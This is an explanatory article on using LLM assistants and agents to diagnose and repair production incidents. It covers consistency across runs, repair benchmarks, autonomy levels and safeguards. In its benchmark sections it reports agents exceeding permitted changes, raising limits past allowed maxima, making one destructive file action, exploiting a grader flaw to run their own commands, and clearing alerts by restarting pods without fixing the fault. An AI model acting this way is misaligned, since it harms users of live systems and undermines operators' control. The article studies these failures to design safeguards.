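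A checker from another company may not be fully independent either. Lu and colleagues compared how often each type of error occurred in failed runs with Qwen and with Doubao. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical proportions, the result was 0.95 when the two models worked in the same agent, compared with 0.77 for different agents. This doesn't show whether both models fail on the same incidents, but it suggests that changing how the checker works may matter more than changing its model.

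The most independent checks use no model. A program that compares timestamps or looks up a caller can be wrong if its data is wrong, but 40,000 alarming messages won't change its result. For checks that do use a model, a team can measure how often the checker shares the agent's errors by collecting the agent's real wrong answers on closed incidents, rather than planted ones, and counting how many the checker flags. The team should also run the checker on right answers, because a checker that rejects everything would catch every error.

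## Whether the same incident gets the same answer

An engineer asks the shop's assistant what to do about the timeouts, and it answers "Restart payment-gw." A colleague asks the same question a minute later and gets "Roll back CHG-20817." Each answer looks reasonable on its own, so neither engineer has a reason to doubt the one they received.

An assistant can be inconsistent in three ways. It can give different answers to the same question on two runs. It can give different answers to two wordings of a question, such as "Why is checkout slow?" and "What is holding up the checkout?" It can also contradict itself within one answer even when the records agree, for example by attributing the slowdown to the smaller connection pool and then recommending renewing the certificate. A careful reader can spot a contradiction within one answer, but someone has to ask again to find variation between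 runs or wordings.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token.

Answers can still vary at temperature zero because of how servers process requests. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server handles several users' requests in one batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Each sum involves rounding, so a different order gives a slightly different total, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes another cause, which applies even when the server handles each request alone. Servers store the processed beginning of a prompt and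 reuse it, which changes how many tokens the chip processes at once.

Engineers can remove the effect of batch size, but doing so lowers throughput. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab got identical output from Qwen3-8B in 1,000 runs, while the server's throughput fell by about 61.5%. A later version reduced the loss to about 34%. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%.

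Repeatable output makes a failure easier to investigate, but it doesn't make the answers better. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0 for four models on 20 questions, and no model's accuracy changed by more than 2 points.

Rewording the question has a larger effect, because the new wording has a different embedding and can retrieve different records. The records also change during an incident. *TriFleetRCA* (2026) describes a Kubernetes diagnosis system that always took the most probable token. Repeated runs on the same fault still sometimes disagreed, because the log lines and events available depended on when the analysis ran. In the shop, payment-gw logs its warning about the full pool at 14:04:31, so a run at 14:04 can't find it but a run at 14:06 can.

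An agent also chooses its own queries, which can differ between runs. Mehta ran each of the four models ten times on 200 HotpotQA questions. Llama 3.1 70B's runs had split by the second step on half of the questions. The model got 71.7% of those questions right, compared with 85.8% of the questions where the runs split later. Harder questions may explain both the early splits and the errors. Jha and colleagues have more direct evidence that the order of an investigation affects the answer. They reordered free agents' investigations to put the path from symptom to cause first, without adding any information, and the agents' majority results improved by 14% to 70%.

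*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared the individual tool calls that six models from 2024 and 2025 made when repeating 19 office tasks ten times each. The models mostly called the same tools in the same order (a similarity of 0.87 out of 1), but the arguments they gave, such as search terms and dates, varied more (0.69). The differences in arguments did not predict errors. That may not hold for incidents, where searching for changes since 14:03 instead of 14:00 misses CHG-20817.

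### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of consistency is the share of pairs of runs that give the same answer. If *N* runs produce several different answers and *n*ₐ of the runs give answer *a*, then

$$\text{pairwise agreement}=\frac{\sum_a n_a(n_a-1)/2}{N(N-1)/2}$$

Suppose the shop's team runs the question ten times, and the assistant recommends a restart seven times and a rollback three times. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 21 agree on a restart and 3 agree on a rollback, so agreement is (21 + 3)/45, or 53%. That is close to the minimum for two answers, 44%, which an even split would give. Because ten runs are a small sample, the assistant's long-run share of "restart" answers could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

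The majority answer is wrong here. If all ten runs had recommended a restart, all ten would have been wrong despite 100% agreement and support from the runbook. Consistency doesn't guarantee sound evidence either. For one type of fault, *TriFleetRCA* reports that the model named the right cause in all five runs but cited the wrong log line each time.

### Variation in the search and in the model

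Hamman and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards*, measured how much of the variation comes from the search. They had a model write five rewordings of each question and retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each rewording. They calculated the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of shared passages by the total number of distinct passages. Two sets of five that share three passages have an overlap of 3/7, or 43%.

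Llama-3.1-8B then answered every rewording twice, once from the passages retrieved for that rewording and once from those retrieved for the original question. A larger model judged whether the two answers gave the same information.

| Question set | Overlap of passages | Answers agree, own passages | Answers agree, same passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5% | 77.8% | 88.5% |
| HotpotQA | 46.0% | 62.5% | 71.9% |
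| MuSiQue | 36.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| Natural Questions | 38.9% | 53.2% | 68.2% |

Giving the model the same passages for each rewording of a question removed between a quarter and a half of the disagreement. The rest came from the model's sensitivity to wording. The search mattered most when the rewordings retrieved very different passages. For the 31% of questions in the Natural Questions dataset where the retrieved passages overlapped by less than 20%, agreement was 41.5% when each rewording used its own passages and 67.0% when they shared the same ones.

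Average accuracy hardly changed. On HotpotQA, the model answered 37.0% of the original questions and 36.4% of the rewordings exactly right, so a team that tracks only average accuracy would not notice the inconsistency.

Tests like this need rewordings that keep the question's meaning. To help with this, Hamman and colleagues gave the model that wrote the rewordings the correct answer. When they left the answer out, accuracy on the rewordings fell to 27.4%, because many of them had a slightly different meaning. Similarly, "Which change made checkout slow?" is not a rewording of "Why is checkout slow?", because it reveals that a change caused the slowness.

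### Training for consistency

Hamman and colleagues also trained models to answer all wordings alike. The model writes *g* answers to each of *n* wordings of a question. Each answer *o* earns a reward equal to its average similarity to the answers for the other wordings:

$$r(o)=\frac{1}{(n-1)g}\sum_{o'}\text{sim}(o,o')$$

The researchers used six wordings of each question, generated four answers to each wording, and measured how similar the answers were by the words they shared. To save time, they compared each answer with only three of the 20 answers to the other wordings. For questions with short answers, they added a reward for correct answers.

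On TriviaQA, agreement across wordings rose from 77.8% to 91.3%, and exactly right answers rose from 56% to 77%. On MuSiQue, agreement rose from 48.2% to 72.3%, and right answers rose from 8% to 23%. Some of the gain in accuracy came from the reward for correct answers. Training on long answers to Natural Questions with the similarity reward alone raised agreement only from 53.2% to 59.3%, and accuracy fell from 61% to 59%.

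A model that answers "restart payment-gw" to every wording of the question earns the maximum similarity reward, even if the answer is wrong. Hamman and colleagues warn that a consistently wrong system may seem more authoritative than an inconsistent one. Operators who try this training should include the reward for correct answers, using closed incidents with confirmed causes.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

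Benchmarks report repeated runs in two ways. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which repeats 507 business tasks 20 times each, uses both. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad \text{pass}^k=p^k$$

If the shop's assistant recommends the rollback 30% of the time, pass@3 is 66% and pass^3 is under 3%. Pass@*k* is a fair measure for programming, where engineers can run tests to find the attempt that works. But Jha and colleagues point out that checking a diagnosis during an outage means carrying out a fix, which is risky.

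The gap between the two measures can be large for incident diagnosis. Jha and colleagues' free agent did best with Gemini 3 Flash, correctly diagnosing 89% of the ITBench incidents in at least one of three runs, 74% in at least two, and 51% in all three. Their map-guided search narrowed the gap. Its F1 score with GPT-5.1 was 88.9 when one good run was enough, and its majority score was 86.1.

Bi and colleagues ran their tests of Codex and the SQL agent three times. With GPT-6 Luna, the agents solved about 85% of the 90 failures at least once but only about half of them every time. With the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, the share solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but the share solved in some runs and not others fell from about a third to 7–8%. The stronger model therefore helped mainly by solving the same failures more consistently. Single runs of the weaker model are a poor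 basis for comparing products, since Codex with Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76% on the same cases.

Models in other fields also succeed at least once on more tasks than they succeed on every time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of 48 data-analysis tasks at least once in three attempts, and 31% all three times. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found mixed results for 22.5% of model-task combinations on Toolathlon, a test of tool use.

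*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) seems to contradict this. It found fairly low variation between runs when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet analysed security incidents. But it measured variation in each task category's average score, which can stay about the same even if the model gets different incidents right in each run.

### Fixing the evidence and the query

If every run uses the same snapshot, a copy of the records saved at a given moment, new log lines can't change the answer, and engineers can later reproduce what the assistant received. Extracting the evidence with a fixed program also gives the assistant the same evidence each time for a given time window. Even so, Bi and colleagues' single-call method, which relies on such a program, gave results that varied between passes on about 30% of the cases with GPT-6 Luna. Snapshots also go out of date, so the assistant has to take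 a new one every few minutes and show the snapshot's time beside the answer.

Canonical queries reduce the effect of wording because a program turns every version of the question into one standard search, such as all changes to checkout and the services it calls in the hour before the alert. Both engineers then get the same records. Filling in the service and the time may also help an agent, since the arguments from Yagubyan's models were much less consistent when the request was vague (0.52, compared with 0.72 for clear requests). But a flaw in the standard search, such as leaving out the services that checkout calls, affects everyone.

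### Comparing answers by their fields

A program can't reliably compare free-text answers. In Yagubyan's tests, fewer than 5% of the final responses matched word for word, even when the agents had called the same tools. Structured output solves this by making the model fill in fixed fields, such as the faulty component, the type of cause, the records it relies on and the proposed action. A program can then count how many runs agree on each field and flag an answer whose action doesn't fit its cause.

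*From Structured Graphs to Unstructured Evidence* (Tacheny, 2026) used fixed fields in 360 runs on nine invented infrastructure incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 named the right components and type of cause in all 90 of its runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 named the right components in every run when the decisive clue was in one place, but in only 63% of runs when it had to combine clues from several places. Fixed fields therefore don't make a weaker model consistent. Always blaming the shared database would have identified the faulty components in eight of the nine incidents, so the incidents were also easy in that respect.

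The list of causes in Tacheny's test includes "unknown". Without that option, a model that lacks evidence would have to pick a cause, and it might pick the same one in several runs.

### Voting over several runs

Taking the most common answer from several runs helps only if the model is right more often than it is wrong. Suppose there are two possible answers and the runs are independent. If a model is right 70% of the time, this method raises its accuracy to 78% with three runs and 92% with eleven. The shop's assistant is right 30% of the time, so its accuracy falls to 22% with three runs and 8% with eleven.

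Across many questions, these gains and losses partly cancel. The table gives Mehta's results for a vote among three runs, and for a stricter rule that accepts an answer only if all three agree.

| Model | One run | Vote of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
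| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting added at most 2 points. Mehta attributes this to agents committing to a wrong path early and following it in most of their runs.

### Disagreement as a reason to call a person

Three of the four models were much more accurate when all three runs agreed, so disagreement is a useful sign that a person should look at the case. Disagreement was also a better sign of a wrong answer than the model's own confidence rating. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between runs scored 0.65 to 0.74, and the ratings scored 0.48 to 0.55.

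Gemini barely gained, though, and agreement between runs may become less informative as models improve. In Mehta's tests, 61% of Claude's errors were on questions where its runs were consistent, compared with 25% of Llama's. The tests used encyclopedia questions, and nobody has measured how well agreement predicts a correct diagnosis in real outages.

In the shop, three runs would disagree 63% of the time, and the assistant would then call the engineer. All three would agree the other 37% of the time, and in about 93% of those cases they would agree on the restart. Agreement alone therefore doesn't justify skipping the checks on evidence.

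When the runs give different answers, the assistant should show the engineer those answers and the records behind them, not just a low confidence score. An engineer who saw that one answer was based on a year-old runbook and another on a change made three minutes before the timeouts would know what to check.

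## From diagnosis to a safe fix

Even after an engineer learns that a smaller connection pool caused the timeouts, checkout stays slow until someone changes the system. Customers are using that system, and a wrong change can do more damage than the original fault.

### What makes an answer actionable

An answer is actionable if the engineer can carry it out, or reject it, without investigating further. It must include a specific action, its target, the evidence for it, its preconditions, a way to check that it worked, and a way to undo it if it didn't. The table compares three answers to the shop's alert against this definition.

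| Part | "Investigate the backend" | "Restart payment-gw" | "Roll back the 14:02 change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific action | No | Yes | Yes |
| Target | No | Yes | Yes, if there was only one change at 14:02 |
| Evidence | No | No | Only the time |
| Preconditions | No | No | No |
| Check that it worked | No | No | No |
| Way back | No | No | No |

"Investigate the backend" does no damage, but the engineer was going to do that anyway. "Restart payment-gw" is easy to follow, which is a problem because it's wrong. Even the right fix lacks half of what the engineer needs. A complete version would be:

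"Set `db.pool.max` on payment-gw from 20 back to 200, which reverses CHG-20817. At 14:04:31 all 20 connections were in use and 143 requests were waiting. First confirm that the setting is still 20 and that the database has room for the extra connections. The fix has worked if no requests are waiting and checkout's p99 stays near 180 ms for ten minutes. If the database starts refusing connections, set the pool back to 20."

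The precondition about the database matters because whoever shrank the pool probably had a reason. If the database was close to its connection limit, a pool of 200 could move the outage from payment-gw to the database.

An answer with all six parts is easier to check, but it can still be wrong, since someone could write an equally thorough plan for the restart.

Models often stop before they have enough detail for a complete answer. For *Cloud-OpsBench*, Lyu and colleagues audited 100 runs in which a model named the right cause without collecting all the evidence for it. In 73 of them, the model stopped at a revealing error message and never looked for the setting or resource behind it, which an engineer would need to know to fix the problem.

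### Choosing the repair

In CloudIR-Bench, where models had only a short first report, about a quarter of the proposed fixes were correct. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) gave models much more information in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* They caused 302 failures in a demonstration web shop and recorded its logs, metrics and Kubernetes state. A model had to name the faulty service and the type of fault, then choose a repair and its target. A repair counted as valid if it was on that incident's list of acceptable repairs.

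Five models with retrieval identified the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents, but only 36.8% to 60.3% of their repairs were valid. The table gives the range across the five models for each type of fault.

| Fault | Right service | Valid repair |
|---|---|---|
| Overloaded processor | 100% | 100% |
| Network delay | 100% | 92–100% |
| Failed pod | 97–100% | 92–100% |
| Aborted web requests | 82–100% | 33–100% |
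| Errors in web requests | 85–98% | 15–75% |
| Memory shortage | 97–100% | 29–65% |
| Failed name lookups (two kinds) | 88–100% | 0% |

The models did well on faults that a routine remedy fixes, such as restarting a service or adding copies of it, but badly on faults whose repair depends on a particular route, limit or dependency. The shop's incident is one of the harder faults because fixing it means changing a particular setting.

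The zero for name-lookup faults seems partly due to the format. A valid repair had to specify which dependency to fix, and one model's plans often left this out. These faults make up 96 of the 302 incidents. Without them, the best model's share of valid repairs would rise from 60% to 88%, so the overall figures understate how well the models handle ordinary repairs.

Qi and colleagues also carried out one model's repairs on a live copy of the system. All 146 repairs that were on the approved lists restored the service. The test excluded recoveries that followed unlisted repairs, so it can't show whether the lists were too strict.

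Retrieval improved the repair even when it didn't improve the diagnosis. One model, GLM, named the right service in 99.7% of incidents with or without retrieval, but its share of valid repairs rose from 31.5% to 60.3% with retrieval. A simple lookup table that was given the correct diagnosis and always chose the same repair for each type of fault did almost as well, choosing correctly 59.9% of the time.

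### Repairs on live systems

A model that can act on a system gets more than one attempt. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) lets agents diagnose and repair 90 failures on running systems. The faults are defects that an agent can correct, such as a wrong port number. Clark and colleagues object to tests that inject failures with tools like Chaos Mesh, which Qi and colleagues used, because the only true repair is to switch the tool off.

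Each agent first submitted a diagnosis, which another model graded, and then tried to repair the system. A program checked whether the fault was gone and the service was healthy. The table shows success rates in a quiet system and in one with unrelated minor disturbances, such as a pod that crashes and recovers.

| Agent and model | Right diagnosis, quiet → disturbed | Repaired, quiet → disturbed | Both, quiet → disturbed |
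|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 75.6% → 76.3% | 60.7% → 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 63.7% → 61.9% | 53.3% → 45.9% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 78.5% → 61.1% | 54.8% → 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% → 38.1% | 40.4% → 41.9% | 27.4% → 26.7% |

Some agents repaired more failures than they diagnosed correctly. They restored the system in 68% to 89% of runs after a correct diagnosis and in 22% to 62% after a wrong one. Sometimes they applied the usual remedy for a symptom without understanding the cause. In other runs, they saw that the failure persisted and tried another fix. In the quiet system, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

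Trial and error does little harm in a test, but in the shop each failed attempt could interrupt customers' payments. An assistant that gives an engineer only one recommendation also cannot correct itself, so Qi and colleagues' single-attempt results are probably a better guide to its usefulness.

Of the 90 problems, 34 come from two 2025 benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. The best agent repaired 83.3% of these older problems in the quiet system. On 13 new kinds of failure, the three agents with stronger models both diagnosed and repaired only 15% to 28%.

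The new failures include overloads that sustain themselves. In one, a service waits only 50 ms for a reply and then retries up to 30 times. A brief slowdown makes every call time out, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the slowdown has passed. No agent identified both interacting causes in any such overload. The shop could have the same problem if checkout retries timed-out payments, because the retries might fill even a pool of 200.

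### When a repair counts

Repair rates depend heavily on what the benchmark counts as a repair. The table compares four rules as *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) describes them.

| Benchmark | A repair counts if |
|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Every service is up afterwards |
| ITBench | The alert clears |
| SREGym | The fault is gone and the system is healthy |
| Incident-Arena | Service stays normal under traffic, the fix survives a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent changed only what it was allowed to |

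Restarting payment-gw would satisfy AIOpsLab's rule, and could satisfy ITBench's if traffic happened to drop. According to Clark and colleagues, a program that simply keeps restarting pods can clear the alert in 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems without fixing the defect.

Fu and colleagues tested ten models on 20 failures in three business applications, allowing an hour per attempt. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, passed 64.3% of its attempts. The table gives averages over all reasoning settings for six of the models.

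| Model | Passed | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | $3.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | $2.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | $3.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39% | $0.81 |
| GLM-5.3 | 31% | $1.97 |
| Grok 4.7 | 26% | $6.27 |

Agents often found the right action easily, but taking it did not guarantee success. They took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, yet 41% of the 1,638 attempts that included every action in the reference solution failed.

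In about half of these failures, the agent stopped too early. It had made the right change, but a backlog was still draining, or the fault had left duplicate records that someone had to clean up. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule. In 38 attempts, it fixed a connection pool and then raised the pool's size past the permitted maximum. In the shop example, the agent would restore the pool to 200, see that checkout was still slow while the queue emptied, and raise it to 2,000.

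Agents that stopped making changes after applying the full fix passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for agents that kept making them. Some agents may have continued because they could see that the fix hadn't worked, so the extra changes didn't necessarily cause the failures. Still, it seems sensible to make an agent wait and measure before it changes anything else. Across eight models with five reasoning settings each, the pass rate rose only from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost more than doubled.

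None of these results compares agents with people. Fu and colleagues cite *DBA-Bench*, a 2026 test on live databases. Human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the failures in that test, and the best automated method safely repaired 17.9%.

### Many faults at once

Real incidents can overlap. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) caused about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at any time, and ran each agent every two minutes. They tested ten methods, nine of them with both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults.

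One method, a simple form of RAG, retrieved current telemetry and wrote a single plan for diagnosis and repair on each run. With Kimi K2.5, it correctly located 39.8% of the faults but repaired none, and failed or slow traffic was 50% higher than with no intervention. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it located fewer faults and also repaired none, but failed or slow traffic was 6.5% lower than with no intervention. Each figure averages three runs, one per application, so chance may explain part of the difference. The results still show that locating a fault didn't guarantee that the method would help.

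The test was deliberately harsh. Each fault disappeared after 4 to 12 minutes, and even the fastest method took a median of nearly 7 minutes for the few repairs it made. In one case, Claude Code found the faulty service but tried two useless configuration changes and a forbidden patch before the right rollback. The fault ended before the rollback could take effect. When Tian and colleagues caused only five faults per run, one agent handled 16.7% of them from detection to repair, but it handled none in the full test.

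A set of fixed rules with no language model had the highest repair rate, 2.4%. It ranked second on the overall score, which also counted grouping alerts and locating faults, behind one configuration of a system that combined fixed rules with a language model.

### How much authority deployed systems have

Bilal and colleagues rank operational agents by autonomy. Each higher level gives a system more authority and requires stronger controls. The last two columns count the 13 systems in their survey that had an agent evaluated on an operational workflow.

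| Rung | What the system may do | Main controls | Systems | With evidence from production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only assistant | Search, summarize, suggest queries | Citations, limits on access | 1 | 1 |
| Analyst | Run diagnostic queries and report a cause | Citations to query results, rules for when to stop | 7 | 5 |
| Planner with limited write access | Propose changes and carry out approved kinds | Policy checks, staged release, rollback plan | 5 | 1 |
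| Closed-loop controller | Keep changing the system within narrow limits | Constant monitoring, automatic rollback, audits | 0 | 0 |

Six of the eight systems that only read data have evidence from real operations, but only one of the five that can propose or make changes does. None of the 13 evaluations covered the full sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, carrying it out and rolling it back.

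Thirteen systems are too few to show how common each kind is in practice, and companies describe some of their agents only in engineering reports or not at all. For example, Amazon and Microsoft launched commercial agents for this work in 2025. The counts also don't measure how much the deployed systems helped. "Production evidence" may be a case study or a deployment report, which doesn't necessarily measure whether the agent helped engineers restore service sooner.

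Two systems in the survey have different levels of authority. MonitorAssistant helps engineers configure monitoring in a cloud service and interpret its alarms, but it doesn't repair anything. Confucius manages networks by turning each procedure into a graph of steps and attaching validation to critical operations.

### Safeguards around a change

The safeguards below apply to the shop in this order:

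1. Turn the runbook into a program with explicit conditions. The restart procedure could check the version of payment-gw and refuse to run on version 4.2 or later, where the bug it was written for no longer exists.
2. Give the assistant read-only access first. It can query logs and change records, but a separate program with its own permissions makes any change.
3. Check each proposed change against fixed rules, such as a maximum pool size and a list of services the assistant may touch.
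4. Try the change on a small share of traffic. One payment-gw server gets the larger pool while the others keep 20 connections.
5. Roll back automatically if errors rise or the database starts refusing connections.
6. Have a person approve any change whose harm the other safeguards can't limit, before it reaches a live server.

Fixed rules would have blocked many of the failures in Fu and colleagues' tests. In 448 failed attempts, an agent changed something outside the permitted list, usually in a part of the system unrelated to the fault. The agents couldn't see the checks, so some of these changes may have been reasonable guesses. If the system had rejected the changes and given the reason, the agents could have tried to correct them.

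An action can follow the rules and still be unwise. In Tian and colleagues' test, only 1.5% of the RAG method's actions with Kimi K2.5 went beyond the services affected by the fault, yet bad traffic still increased. Bilal and colleagues add that passing a check guarantees only the properties the check covers. For example, a rule about pool size doesn't cover how many connections the database has left.

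The program that enforces the rules must also be out of the agent's reach. In an earlier version of Fu and colleagues' benchmark, an agent exploited a flaw to run its own commands on the grading system. Destructive actions seem rare with leading models. *InfraBench* (2026) recorded one destructive file-system action by Grok 4.5 in 36 trials, and none by Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5.

A trial on one server tests the diagnosis as well as the fix. If the queue empties on the server with 200 connections and stays full on the others, the pool was almost certainly the problem. The trial has to run under realistic load, because the original change to 20 connections would have passed at a quiet hour.

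Automatic rollback needs similar care with timing, because it will undo a correct repair if it triggers while a backlog is still draining. Clark and colleagues credit Stratus's high repair rate in the quiet system to its ability to undo a failed attempt and try again. That rate fell by 17 points when they added unrelated disturbances, while Claude Code's hardly changed. Rollback can easily restore a setting, but it can't recover payments that a restart cut off.

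### When to wait for approval

Human approval delays every repair, including the right ones. Suppose a proposed action is wrong with probability *q*, the reviewer rejects a share *s* of wrong actions, each wrong action does as much harm as *C* more minutes of outage, and approval takes *d* minutes. If reviewers never reject a right action, approval is worth the delay when

$$q\,s\,C>d$$

Suppose 30% of the shop assistant's proposals are wrong, a wrong restart does as much harm as 60 minutes of outage, and approval takes 5 minutes. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong proposals saves 0.3 × 0.5 × 60 = 9 minutes per incident on average, so approval is worthwhile. If the reviewer catches only a fifth of them, approval isn't worthwhile, because it saves 3.6 minutes on average but takes 5.

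Over-reliance is therefore a problem even when a person has to approve every proposal. A reviewer who has seen 20 good proposals in a row may approve the next without reading it, so the review still adds delay but loses most of its protective value. A convincing explanation can have the same effect, especially if an attacker planted it in the telemetry.

Reviewers can check a proposal faster if they don't have to read the agent's whole conversation. Bilal and colleagues recommend giving them a fixed package with the exact change, its preconditions, the results of completed checks, the plan for a limited trial, the rollback steps and links to the evidence. The package contains nearly everything in the definition of an actionable answer. A team can estimate *s* by adding wrong proposals from closed incidents to a practice queue and counting how many its reviewers reject.

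The other safeguards also affect whether approval is worthwhile. If a trial on one of 20 servers limits the harm of a wrong action to the equivalent of a 3-minute outage, the same reviewer who catches half of the errors saves only 0.45 minutes on average. The shop could then approve this kind of pool change once, in advance, and let the assistant start the trial immediately. The shop should still require a person's approval for restarts, deletions and anything else that rollback can't undo.
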